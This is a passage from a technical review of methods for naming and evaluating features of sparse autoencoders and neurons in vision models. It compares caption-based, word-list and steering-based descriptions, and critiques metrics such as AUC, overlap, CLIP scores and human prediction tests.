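Unlike the nearest-word rule, this procedure can leave a feature unnamed, because the prompt allows the model to reply that it cannot produce a description and instructs it to do so if only a few scattered spots are visible. This instruction should keep some meaningless features from getting a name, but it probably also rejects early-layer features that are active on one or two patches per image, which people can often interpret once they see those patches enlarged.

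The idea is older than SAEs on image models. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, the first automatic method for writing free-form descriptions of single visual features. According to *DeViL* (2023), it learned from over 50,000 human-written descriptions of the active regions in neurons' top 15 images. MILAN looks for a description that is likely given a neuron's active regions but not so generic that people would use it for almost any neuron. CLIP-Dissect scores single words with a variant of this criterion.

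Describe-and-Dissect, from *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), needs no training. It adds crops of the active regions to the image set, captions the most activating images and has GPT summarise the captions into several candidate descriptions. An image generator draws each candidate, and the method keeps the one whose pictures activate the neuron best. This last step can rule out a description that fits the most activating images but not what the neuron responds to.

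Zhang and colleagues checked a sample of their descriptions but did not select among candidates in this way. Two experts each judged 60 descriptions, and in 75% of the 120 judgements the description matched the active regions. GPT-4o accepted 89% of a sample of 600. The test doesn't show whether the descriptions hold for images outside the top five, so a feature for tennis courts could pass with the description "tennis balls".

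The same researchers found many features for colours, shapes and simple patterns, which tend to be strongly active on most images. In one joyful picture, a feature for happiness ranked only 78th by activation, below many low-level features. When they looked for features related to emotions, they skipped some of the most active ones to avoid low-level features. This was reasonable for their purpose, but it means their most striking examples come from a part of the dictionary that is easy to describe in words.

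### Free descriptions against word lists

Do free descriptions fit better than names from a list? Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, built a benchmark for comparing them. An image generator draws 50 pictures of whatever the description refers to, and the researchers record how strongly the neuron responds to these pictures and to a control set of natural images. The main score is

AUC = share of pairs (a, b) with a < b

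where a is the neuron's activation on a control image and b its activation on a generated one. A perfect description scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. As a check, Kopf and colleagues used output neurons of classifiers, whose correct names are known. The correct names scored 0.98 to 0.99 on average, and random names 0.44 to 0.49.

They then tested 50 inner neurons in each of six models. MILAN's free descriptions averaged between 0.44 and 0.65, depending on the model. CLIP-Dissect, which uses a word list, averaged between 0.78 and 0.95. INVERT, which picks from a dataset's labels, averaged between 0.73 and 0.96.

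This result favors fixed vocabularies, with two caveats. MILAN often wrote descriptions such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which Kopf and colleagues note are hard for an image generator to draw. "Similar patterns" is a useless description, but "white areas" could be exactly right for some neurons, and the score can't distinguish the two cases. The researchers had also added the datasets' class names to CLIP-Dissect's word list, which raised its scores.

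Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, removed those extra names and compared the two fixed-vocabulary methods with newer open-ended ones. Their method, LINE, starts with a list of ImageNet class names, each scored by the neuron's average activation on pictures of that class. A language model uses the list to propose a new concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds and a final attempt at a summary, LINE picks the concept with the highest score. For one neuron, the list began with entries such as "pool table" and "dumbbell", and LINE arrived at "weightlifting".

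The researchers also ran a second test, which uses photographs instead of generated images. It measures the correlation, over a large set of photographs, between a neuron's activation and SigLIP's score for how similar each photograph is to the label. The table averages their results for 100 neurons in each of four convolutional classifiers. It leaves out two vision transformers because a bug affected Describe-and-Dissect on those models.

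| Method | Source of the names | AUC on CoSy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | class names and free proposals | 0.95 | 0.056 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | free description | 0.83 | 0.058 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 20,000 common words | 0.89 | 0.032 |
| INVERT | ImageNet class names | 0.84 | 0.033 |

On CoSy, one free method comes first and the other last, but both do clearly better than both word lists in the correlation test. A free description may therefore follow a neuron's behaviour across all images better even if its pictures don't activate the neuron as strongly. However, all four correlations are very low, so no method comes close to predicting how active a neuron will be on an ordinary photograph.

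LINE leads on CoSy partly because it searches for labels whose generated pictures activate the neuron, which is also what CoSy tests for. By default, both use the same image generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its CoSy score fell but stayed above those of the other methods.

On average, a concept proposed by the language model was chosen over the class names in the initial list for 25% of neurons. When the researchers started with only a tenth of the class names, that share rose to as much as 58%, and the AUC fell by at most 0.06. So LINE is good at replacing words missing from the list. This helps with features that a word or short phrase can describe, but the results are weaker evidence that LINE can describe textures and artifacts, since the neurons in the main comparison came from late layers, where objects and scenes are most common.

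In earlier layers, LINE still had a higher average AUC than any other method, above 0.8, but a high AUC there can be misleading. For example, the neuron that CLIP-Dissect named "zebra" probably detects stripes. Almost every generated zebra would activate it more than a typical control image does, so the AUC would be close to 1 even if the neuron also responds to striped shirts. Kopf and colleagues saw the same kind of mistake in a classifier's second layer, where several methods gave complicated object names to neurons that detect simple patterns.

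*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) examined this weakness more generally. Its sanity checks determine whether removing correct labels from a concept or adding wrong ones makes a score worse. AUC failed at least one check, as did tests that use only the highest-activating images.

LINE's own results may contain an example of the problem. Among the neurons most important to one classifier for recognising daisies, LINE named one "sulphur-crested cockatoo", while another free-form method called it "flower". Daisies have white petals around a yellow centre, and this cockatoo is white with a yellow crest, so the neuron may simply respond to yellow next to white, though neither name mentions a colour. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would explain why both names scored well enough to be chosen.

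### Adding a feature to a blank image

Example images always contain more than the feature, so the language model has to guess which part matters. Ferrando and colleagues avoid this in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* by using an image with nothing in it. They work with vision-language models, in which an image encoder passes its output to a language model:

1. Feed a plain white image to the encoder.
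2. At the layer where the SAE was trained, add the feature's decoder vector to the activations at every patch.
3. Let the rest of the encoder and the language model run as usual.
4. Ask the language model to describe the "highlighted element" in the image in one sentence.

In symbols, the description e is a sample from

p(e | P, h₁ + αdᵢ, …, hₙ + αdᵢ)

Here P is the prompt, h₁ to hₙ are the patch vectors of the white image at the chosen layer, dᵢ is the decoder vector, and α sets the strength of the intervention. The researchers chose α using 500 features. Black images and random noise gave results similar to those from white images.

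Once the SAE is trained, the method doesn't need a collection of images, and each description takes a single run of the model on one image. Captioning top images, by contrast, requires running a whole dataset through the encoder first.

An earlier experiment gave some reason to doubt that this would work. Zhang and colleagues steered their model while asking it what it saw in a white image, and only 11 of 100 object features changed the answer. However, they intervened inside the language model rather than in the image encoder.

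Ferrando and colleagues also tested a hybrid. It shows the language model the feature's top five images, as captioning does, but adds αdᵢ to the activations for those images. The images provide the context in which the feature is active, and adding αdᵢ makes the feature more prominent.

They trained SAEs with 8,192 features on the encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3 and compared steering, captioning and the hybrid on four scores:

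- Overlap (intersection over union, or IoU): a segmentation model marks the regions that fit the description. The score is the area that these regions share with the feature's active patches, divided by the area that either covers.
- AUC: as in CoSy, the chance that a picture generated from the description activates the feature more than a random photograph does.
- Synthetic activation: the feature's average activation on the generated pictures.
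- CLIP score: the cosine similarity in CLIP between the description and the active regions of the top images.

For captioning and the hybrid, they tried two ways of showing where a feature is active: masks that hide the inactive patches, and heatmaps that colour the active ones but leave the whole image visible. These are the results for the middle layer of each encoder:

| Model | Method | Overlap | AUC | Synthetic activation | CLIP score |
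|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Steering | 0.211 | 0.675 | 0.324 | 0.186 |
| Gemma 3 | Top images, masks | 0.211 | 0.723 | 0.330 | 0.190 |
| Gemma 3 | Top images, heatmaps | 0.198 | 0.791 | 0.364 | 0.187 |
| Gemma 3 | Hybrid, masks | 0.216 | 0.788 | 0.461 | 0.193 |
| Gemma 3 | Hybrid, heatmaps | 0.203 | 0.838 | 0.505 | 0.189 |
| InternVL3 | Steering | 0.220 | 0.655 | 0.141 | 0.191 |
| InternVL3 | Top images, masks | 0.224 | 0.768 | 0.187 | 0.199 |
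| InternVL3 | Top images, heatmaps | 0.201 | 0.775 | 0.183 | 0.187 |
| InternVL3 | Hybrid, masks | 0.228 | 0.823 | 0.254 | 0.199 |
| InternVL3 | Hybrid, heatmaps | 0.203 | 0.833 | 0.252 | 0.191 |

Steering alone roughly matches captioning on overlap, but its AUC is clearly lower. The hybrid is best or tied for best on every metric. In a later layer of Gemma 3, the hybrid again leads on every metric except overlap, where steering alone is slightly better.

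To check that the descriptions depend on the feature, the researchers also steered with random vectors of the same length. On a sample of 1,000 features, the AUC fell from 0.691 to 0.439 and the synthetic activation from 0.353 to 0.008, so the real decoder vectors do convey something specific. The other two scores fell much less, with overlap going from 0.204 to 0.149 and the CLIP score from 0.186 to 0.179. Small differences in these two scores are therefore hard to interpret, because a description of a random direction still gets almost three quarters of the normal overlap and 96% of the normal CLIP score.

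Steering improved as the size of the language model, Gemma 3, increased from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters. But when given the white image without steering, the largest model described a "stylized depiction of a bird in flight", while the two smaller ones correctly described a blank white space. If a feature has too little effect on the model, its description may therefore be a similar invention. Comparing it with the description of the unsteered image would catch the most obvious cases.

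Another check is to compare the sentences from steering and captioning. When the two had similar meanings, the captioning sentence tended to score better on every measure except Gemma 3's CLIP score. This makes sense because the two methods use different evidence and are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance.

For each feature, Ferrando and colleagues then ranked the three descriptions on all the scores and selected the best one. The hybrid won most often, and steering and captioning won about equally often. The winning descriptions from steering included more low-level ones, such as textures and repeating patterns. So although steering has lower average scores, it seems to help describe features that object names don't capture.

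Steering is probably less useful for features that depend on location. It adds the same vector to every patch, so a feature that is normally active only on the top row becomes active everywhere, and the pattern that defines it disappears. The same applies to features that respond to a change between neighbouring areas. For one depth feature, steering produced a description that begins "Blurred, out-of-focus background". This could be correct, but we might also expect it if the feature responds to the boundary between a sharp subject and a blurred background, because steering can't reproduce a boundary.

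### Background features with animal descriptions

Ferrando and colleagues noticed that captioning often labels background features as animals. One feature's top images showed birds in flowering trees, and captioning produced "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms." Steering produced a description of thin, intertwining branches with berries, and the hybrid produced "Flowering tree branch." In captioning, the language model describes what is most noticeable in the images instead of what activates the feature, a mistake the researchers call contextual bias.

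To measure it, they took the 300 features with the largest difference in overlap between steering and captioning. Gemma 3 sorted each description into "background", "animal" or "other". They then counted the features that had a background description from steering but an animal description from another method:

| Model | Display of the active regions | Top images | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | masks | 23 (7.7%) | 12 (4.0%) |
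| Gemma 3 | heatmaps | 125 (41.7%) | 116 (38.7%) |
| InternVL3 | masks | 19 (6.3%) | 13 (4.3%) |
| InternVL3 | heatmaps | 125 (41.7%) | 117 (39.0%) |

(The paper prints 47.7% for captioning with heatmaps on Gemma 3, but 125 of 300 is 41.7%.)

These percentages don't measure how common the bias is in the whole dictionary, because the researchers selected the features on which the two methods disagreed most. The 125 cases are 1.6% of the 7,690 features that were ever active, although there may be more among the features they didn't examine. The paper also reports zero cases for steering, but its counting method guarantees this result, because a feature counts as a case only if steering described it as background. If steering described an animal feature as background, the mistake would count against captioning.

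Still, the difference between masks and heatmaps is convincing. The number of animal descriptions falls by more than 80% when a mask hides the bird. With heatmaps, the language model can still see the bird and describes it, even though it is prompted to describe only the highlighted patches. The hybrid helps a little, but much less than hiding the animal does.

Heatmaps nonetheless have a higher AUC than masks in the main results, and contextual bias itself could be part of the reason. An image generator prompted for a bird on a branch amid blossoms draws the branch and the blossoms too. A feature for branches will be strongly active on these pictures, so the wrong description gets a high score. Overlap is better at catching this mistake, since a segmentation model prompted to find the bird will mark the wrong patches.

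But overlap can give a correct animal description a low score when the feature depends on the animal without firing on it. DINOv2's "Elsewhere" feature around rabbits depends on the rabbit, yet "grass" would get a good overlap score and "rabbit" a bad one. To tell whether an animal description is a mistake, one has to remove the animal from a few pictures and see whether the feature stays active.

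### Correct descriptions that score badly

All of these scores depend on another model that has to turn the text into a region, an embedding or a picture. If that model can't handle the description, the score is low even when the description is right. Zhang and colleagues reported overlap and CLIP scores for each type of feature, which gives some idea of where this happens. The last column shows the CLIP score when they replaced the top images with random ones:

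| Type of description | Overlap | CLIP score | CLIP score, random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 0.20 | 24.4 | 18.1 |
| Object | 0.19 | 24.0 | 18.2 |
| Part | 0.21 | 23.5 | 18.1 |
| Material | 0.39 | 24.1 | 18.1 |
| Texture | 0.21 | 20.9 | 18.4 |
| Colour | 0.10 | 20.3 | 19.6 |

The CLIP score is 5.8 points above the random level for objects, 2.5 for textures and only 0.7 for colours. Colour descriptions may be worse than object descriptions, or CLIP and the segmentation model may be worse at checking them; we can't tell which from the scores alone. The six description types don't include position or image quality. A language model had to put every description into one of them, so "the left edge of the frame" would have ended up under "part" or "scene".

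A correct description can score poorly. For example, "top row of the image" correctly describes a feature that is active on the top row of every image, but it names no object, so a segmentation model that searches for objects has little to mark. The CLIP score is also likely to be low, because captions rarely mention the top row.

The AUC for this feature would be about 0.5 even with a perfect image generator. The feature is about equally active on all images, so a generated picture has roughly an even chance of activating it more than a control photograph does:

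P(a < b) ≈ 1/2

This is the score a random description would get. AUC only measures differences between whole images, and this feature doesn't distinguish between them, so the score isn't the fault of the description or the generator.

Features for processing artifacts have a different problem, because an image generator may not reproduce the artifact. Given the prompt "JPEG compression artifacts", a generator may draw a coarse, pixelated illustration without the regular block edges of a real JPEG, so a feature that responds to these edges could stay inactive. Compression also affects the whole picture, so a segmentation model would have to mark everything or nothing.

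This matters because researchers use the scores to discard descriptions. Before mapping their dictionary, Ferrando and colleagues removed every feature whose best description had an overlap below 0.2 or a synthetic activation below 0.3. About 5,000 of the 7,690 active features remained. Some of the roughly 2,700 removed features probably have no clear pattern, but others may have had a correct description that the segmentation model or the image generator couldn't use. The map may therefore make the dictionary look more object-like than it is.

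Simpler tests work better for these features. A program can draw the region for "top row" and compare it with the activation map, without a segmentation model. It can also save ordinary photographs at several JPEG quality settings instead of using an image generator to produce artifacts.

No single automatic score seems able to replace such tests. Chiaburu and colleagues found that the established interpretability measures for image SAEs do not correlate with one another or with the team's own measure, which uses captions to predict activations. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) reject overlap and CLIP scores for datasets of similar categories, such as bird species, because the models used to compute the scores may not be able to tell the categories apart.

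Gu and colleagues also use steering, but they turn the result into a picture instead of a sentence. They weaken or strengthen a feature in a photograph as Stevens and colleagues did with the sand feature, but only in the patches that account for most of the feature's activation. A decoder that another group trained to rebuild images from patch vectors then produces the altered picture.

Steering can separate features that look identical in a panel of top images. In one example, two features are active on nearly the same regions of the same pictures. The reconstructions suggest that one represents whether a pattern of spots is present and the other how dense the spots are. A language model that saw only the top images could easily have given both the same description. The decoder can show only the changes it has learned to produce, but someone who compares the reconstructions can see the spots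 move closer together without needing a phrase for it.

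## Testing whether words predict when a feature fires

Researchers can also test an explanation by giving it to a reader, showing the reader new images and asking which ones activate the feature. This test doesn't require turning the explanation into a region, an embedding or a generated picture. The reader can be a person or a model. The explanation can be a sentence or a set of example images, so the same test can measure how much accuracy readers lose when they have only words instead of example images.

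*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* defines a good explanation in similar terms, as an approximation, in a form people can understand, of the function that turns inputs into activations. Its example has six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that is active only on the three pets:

| Name | Active images that fit the name | Fitting images that are active | Overlap of the two sets |
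|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| "cat" | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| "pet" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "animal" | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Both "pet" and "animal" fit all three active images, so someone who sees only those images can't tell which word is better. The images of the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, on which the feature is inactive, show that "animal" is too broad. A prediction test therefore needs inactive images, and their choice matters because if they showed a chair, a bridge and a lamp, "animal" would predict the feature's activity as well as "pet".

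Top-activating images also cover only a small part of what a unit does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off the neurons of an image classifier one at a time and measured how much this changed the classifier's performance on each image. The 15 images that MILAN uses accounted for 0.26% of a neuron's total effect on average, and the 100 that CLIP-Dissect uses accounted for 1.5%. One neuron was most active on snow and skiing, but at lower activations it responded to dog-like animals. The percentages are probably higher for SAE features, which are inactive on most images, but a description can still miss what a feature responds to at lower activations.

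### Ten examples or one description

The distinction between coherence and describability comes from an experiment on image clusters, not SAE features. In *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) studied SeLa and MoCo, two methods that learn from unlabelled images. SeLa sorts the images into 3,000 clusters as it learns. MoCo produces only vectors, so the researchers grouped these into 3,000 clusters.

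Participants saw ten images from a cluster and two new images, one from the cluster and one from outside it, and chose the one that fitted better. Other participants saw a short description instead of the ten images. Write S for the ten examples, D for the description, x₀ for the new image from the cluster, x₁ for the one from outside, and z for a coin flip (0 or 1) that decides their order. The participant's guess h should equal z:

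coherence = E[z = h(S, x_z, x_(1−z))]

describability = E[z = h(D, x_z, x_(1−z))]

Both are simply the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 50%. In total, 25,829 participants answered about 12,000 different questions.

The researchers grouped the clusters into bands by purity, which is 1 if all of a cluster's images belong to one ImageNet class and falls as the images spread over more classes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for ten clusters in each band. People wrote the descriptions. The outside image came from the most similar other cluster in the last two columns and was chosen at random in the others.

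| Purity | SeLa, examples | SeLa, description | MoCo, examples | MoCo, description | SeLa, examples, similar cluster | MoCo, examples, similar cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 71.8 | 84.2 | 89.8 | 78.3 | 55.3 | 56.8 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 94.2 | 95.3 | 93.8 | 95.0 | 60.0 | 63.2 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 97.2 | 94.3 | 96.5 | 96.5 | 71.8 | 62.5 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 99.7 | 97.0 | 98.8 | 96.3 | 63.2 | 64.7 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 98.0 | 95.8 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 65.3 | 63.5 |
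| 0.8–0.9 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 97.8 | 63.8 | 64.3 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 98.5 | 72.2 | 74.8 |

Above a purity of 0.4, accuracy from descriptions is at most three points below accuracy from examples. Many of these clusters match no ImageNet class, so a group of images can be easy to recognise and describe even if it has no label. Laina and colleagues also ran the test on 20 ImageNet classes, where participants got 99.0% right from examples and 95.6% from the class name. A few of the names, such as "admiral" for a butterfly, may have been unfamiliar.

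In the lowest band, which is the most relevant to features that resist naming, descriptions beat examples by 12 points for SeLa but lost by 11 points for MoCo. Laina and colleagues say a description does better when it states the common property more clearly than a few images can, as with "low quality photo". Clusters in this band often consist of blurry or grainy pictures. Words work better than examples for at least some image-quality concepts, because someone who sees ten grainy pictures of different things may well look for a common subject and miss the graininess.

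However, "low quality photo" was only tested on separating the cluster from random ImageNet pictures, most of which are presumably decent. When the other image came from the most similar cluster, accuracy with examples fell to between 55% and 75%. The researchers report no such results for descriptions. If the most similar cluster also consisted of poor photographs, "low quality photo" would not help tell the two clusters apart.

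The drop can occur even when the clusters are coherent, because with 3,000 clusters for 1,000 classes, the most similar cluster often shows the same thing, and then no explanation could help. A large SAE dictionary poses the same problem when it has dozens of features for curves or outlines. A test with random images shows whether "curve" separates a feature from pictures in general, but checking whether it separates the feature from its neighbours requires similar images.

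This also explains how poor captions can get good scores. Laina and colleagues' method automatically captions each image in a cluster, then picks the caption closest to the others in that cluster and furthest from those in other clusters. In every purity band, its captions came within six points of the accuracy of human descriptions. Yet it gave 27 of the SeLa clusters the same caption, "biological species perched on a branch". That caption can't distinguish the 27 clusters from one another, but it is usually enough to pick the right image over a random one, which seldom shows a bird on a branch.

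The method also made mistakes similar to those of programs that caption SAE features. It labeled a cluster of felt objects "tennis ball" and a cluster of black circles "cup of coffee".

The results carry over only partly to SAE features, because an image belongs as a whole to exactly one cluster but activates many features, each to a different degree and often in only a few patches.

### How well people locate and describe SAE features

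Forced-choice tests became common for single units in image classifiers too. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people images that strongly activate a unit, then asked which of two new images activated it more. People chose correctly 92% of the time after seeing natural images and 82% of the time after seeing synthetic images optimised to activate the unit.

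Tests of this kind often also show images with very low activation, which can reveal the answer. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated one such test but replaced the top images with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for one classifier and 53.6% for another, apparently by ruling out the image that resembled the low-activation examples. In the original study, participants scored 83% for the first classifier and 80% for the second, but subtracting these baselines reverses the order. Laina and colleagues avoided this problem by showing only examples that belong to the cluster.

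Colin and colleagues then tested SAE features from six vision transformers without a forced choice. Each participant saw a feature's nine top images, maps of the areas that matter for its activation, and a synthetic image. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature in a new image, while others wrote a short description. The analysis used about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

To score a click, the researchers take the map for the new image and find the share p of its pixels with a value no higher than at the clicked point. They also find the corresponding share m for the map's average value. The score is

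s = 0.5 · p / m, if p is below m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

A click on the feature's maximum scores 1, and a click on a point of average value scores 0.5, whether the feature is concentrated in one spot or spread over the image.

The median click score was 0.86 for a transformer trained on labelled images, about 0.80 for CLIP and DINOv3, and 0.71 for DINOv2 and SigLIP. So people can often tell from images alone where a feature will be active, but how often depends on the model. Scores were higher for models whose features are concentrated in small areas, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between concentration and click score. The correlation is based on only six models, but it is consistent with image-wide features being difficult because their maps are diffuse.

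The descriptions are harder to judge. Colin and colleagues used CLIP to measure how similar each description was to crops from the feature's top images, which is a weak test for textures and colours. Median similarity was 0.25 to 0.27, compared with 0.19 for mismatched pairs. They also checked whether different people described the same feature in similar words. DINOv2 had the lowest agreement and the least accurate clicks. But participants were most confident about their DINOv2 descriptions, so confidence is a poor guide to whether a description is right.

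Nobody then used these descriptions to predict anything. A second group could have read them, without seeing the example images, and clicked on the same new images. The difference between the two groups' clicks would have shown how much the descriptions leave out.

### Captions in place of images

Chiaburu and colleagues, whose 27 SAEs combined excellent reconstruction with poor explanations, did test predictions from words, using a language model as the reader. They adapted the autointerpretability score, a standard test for features of language models. For each feature, it works as follows:

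1. Take the ten images with the highest average activation and divide each into a 4 × 4 grid. A captioning model describes the texture, shapes and colours in every cell.
2. Give a language model the captions for five of these images, together with the feature's activation in each cell on a scale from 0 to 10. It writes a one-sentence explanation.
3. Give a language model the explanation and the captions for ten other images, namely the remaining five top images and five random ones. It predicts the activation in each of the 160 cells.
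4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

TopK SAEs had the worst averages over a dictionary's features, at 0.02 to 0.16. Standard SAEs averaged 0.15 to 0.35, and a third design, which selects its features one after another, averaged 0.28 to 0.43.

Generalising from the low scores is risky because these dictionaries have unusually many features active at once. On a typical patch, about half of the features were active in the standard SAEs and 20% in the TopK SAEs. The third design used 100 of 12,288 features per patch, or 0.8%, which is far more than the 8 of 32,000 in Fel and colleagues' dictionary. Low sparsity can't fully explain the low scores, though, since the standard SAEs were the least sparse and still scored higher than the TopK SAEs.

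As a control, Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions between cells. For one dictionary, the average score fell from 0.35 to −0.01. The score therefore depends on the captions' content rather than on the language model's guesses about how activations are usually distributed.

They also ran a small user study with two features, one for bare branches and one for water. Participants looked at the images instead of captions, wrote an explanation and then predicted the activation in each cell as low, medium or high. The researchers kept the answers of 16 people. Over 14 images, the correlation between the language model's scores and the participants' scores was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87, so the agreement could be anything from slight to very strong. Both features have an obvious one-word name, so the study doesn't show whether the score is valid for features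 without one.

The language model predicted the activations of both features better than people did on average, with correlations of 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water. Most participants identified the right concept but had trouble estimating the activations. A low score can therefore mean that the reader is bad at predicting, even if the explanation is good.

An explanation can score well and still be incomplete. In a dictionary for bird photographs, one feature's explanation described green vegetation and scored 0.76. It didn't mention the sky, although the language model that wrote it was given a cell with a caption about a cloudy sky and an activation of 6. That activation was as high as that of a cell showing a leaf and higher than that of one showing grass.

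Two choices in the procedure could make scores too high. The first is the mixture of top and random images. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* found that correlation passes the paper's sanity checks when computed over a whole dataset, but not on such a mixture. If a feature is active only on rippled water, the explanation "water" will reduce accuracy only slightly as long as few of the random images show calm water. The second is the use of the same model to write the explanations and make the predictions. Oikarinen and Weng recommend two different models, because the same misunderstanding can affect both steps and go unnoticed.

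For hard-to-name features, though, the bigger risk is a score that is too low, because captions leave out visual detail. Chiaburu and colleagues found that the most common words in the explanations were rather generic. The procedure also averages activations over the 12 to 16 patches in each cell, so a feature active on a single patch almost disappears from the average.

The captions leave out position, because the captioning model receives one cell at a time and isn't prompted to describe where the cell lies in the frame. A feature that fires on the top row would probably get a low score, even though the words "top row" would predict it almost perfectly. The researchers note that newer models could process the images directly, without captions.

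### Reconstructing the image after changing one feature

Gu and colleagues do use such a model, GPT-5.6-Terra, and they compare sentences with several kinds of images as explanations. One kind is the picture reconstruction described in the previous section, with a weakened and a strengthened version side by side. To make these versions, they multiply the feature's activation by a factor (0 removes the feature, 2 doubles its activation) in the smallest set of patches that holds 80% of the activation, with a minimum of four patches.

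In one example, a feature's top images show birds with pale tail feathers. Comparing them with low-activation images doesn't settle whether the feature responds to the tail's colour, pose or prominence, or to the bird being in flight. In the reconstructions, strengthening the feature turns the tail bright white, which suggests that it responds to colour. "Bright white tail feathers" is then a good description, and although the pictures were needed to find it, readers can understand it without them.

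Features of the CLS token need an extra step, because the decoder reconstructs images only from patch vectors. Gu and colleagues compute how the CLS feature's activation would change if each patch vector changed slightly, which gives a gradient gₚ for every patch p. They then rank the patch features by

σₖ = Σ |zₚₖ · (gₚ · dₖ)|

where zₚₖ is the activation of patch feature k at patch p, dₖ is its decoder vector, and the sum runs over the patches with the largest gradients. A patch feature ranks high if it is both active in the image and able to influence the CLS feature. The researchers combine the decoder vectors of the highest-ranked features and move the patch vectors in that direction. One CLS feature for cars made the headlights taller and brighter in several pictures. Moving the patch vectors directly along the gradient soon ruined the picture.

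### Text against images

To compare explanations, Gu and colleagues trained SAEs on DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 for each of four datasets: two of birds (NABirds and CUB), one of cars, and ImageNet. From each SAE, they selected 1,000 patch features and five pairs of new images per feature. The two images in a pair had to be more similar overall than 99% of random pairs, but the feature's activation in one had to be less than 15% of its activation in the other. GPT-5.6-Terra received an explanation and chose the image with the higher activation. The table shows how often it was right, in percent, where guessing would give 50:

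| Dataset and model | Text | Top images | Top images and reconstructions | Top and bottom images | All three kinds of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB, DINOv3 | 59.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| CUB, SigLIP 2 | 59.1 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 61.5 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
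| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 61.4 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

Bottom images are images with low activation. The text is a single sentence that GPT-5.6-Terra wrote after seeing the top images.

Text does worse than top images in all eight rows. The gap is only 0.6 to 0.7 points on ImageNet, which is within the margin of error for 5,000 pairs. On birds and cars, it is 1.2 to 5.9 points, and those gaps matter more because no score in the table is very far above chance, which is 50%. For CUB with DINOv3, text is 9.0 points above chance and top images are 14.3 points above, so text keeps about 63% of the images' advantage, compared with about 97% on ImageNet.

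The difference between the datasets makes sense because a pair of ImageNet images may show different kinds of objects, which a sentence can easily convey, whereas two similar birds often differ in a shade or a marking. A description such as "pale tail feathers" may fit both birds.

Bottom images help more than reconstructions. Adding bottom images to the top images raises accuracy by 4 to 7 points on birds and cars and by about 2 on ImageNet. Adding reconstructions to the top and bottom images raises accuracy in seven of the eight rows, but by less than two points each. The bottom images may help partly through elimination, as they did in Colin and colleagues' control. Elimination should be harder here because the two images in each pair are similar, but Gu and colleagues report no control with uninformative top images to test this.

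The comparison between text and top images also leaves open whether the fault lies with words in general or with this particular sentence. In a smaller test with 200 features from NABirds and DINOv3, GPT-5.6-Terra wrote a sentence from each set of images, and the researchers compared the sentence with the images themselves:

| Evidence | Sentence written from it | Images themselves | Difference |
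|---|---|---|---|
| Top images | 62.9 | 63.4 | 0.5 |
| Top images and reconstructions | 64.7 | 65.4 | 0.7 |
| Top and bottom images | 67.3 | 69.4 | 2.1 |
| All three | 67.1 | 72.9 | 5.8 |

A sentence based on top and bottom images scored 67.3%, compared with 63.4% for the top images alone. Much of the weakness of ordinary descriptions may therefore come from the evidence their writer saw. With more evidence, the images do better than the sentence, which stops improving. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of a concise sentence. But their prompt asked for exactly one concise sentence, so the result doesn't show how well a paragraph could do.

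The sample is also small. In another test with 200 features from the same dictionary, accuracy with top images was 70.6% instead of 63.4%, so these accuracies depend heavily on which features are in the sample. Differences within one sample are more reliable, and the gap of 5.8 points is probably real.

GPT-5.6-Terra both wrote and judged the sentences. If it consistently misuses a word, it can still use its own descriptions correctly, but a person might do worse with them. The true gap between text and images would then be larger than the table suggests. An expert on birds, however, might write better sentences than the model, which would make the gap smaller. No people took part in this benchmark, so it doesn't directly measure how much human readers lose when they get text instead of images.

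Part of the example images' lead may also come from things that merely accompany the feature. Suppose all of a feature's top images show terns, and a test pair consists of a tern and a gull. A reader who chooses the tern will usually be right, even without knowing that the feature responds to white tails. A sentence about white tails doesn't give this clue. The researchers matched the pairs, which reduces the problem but can't remove it if the species look alike.

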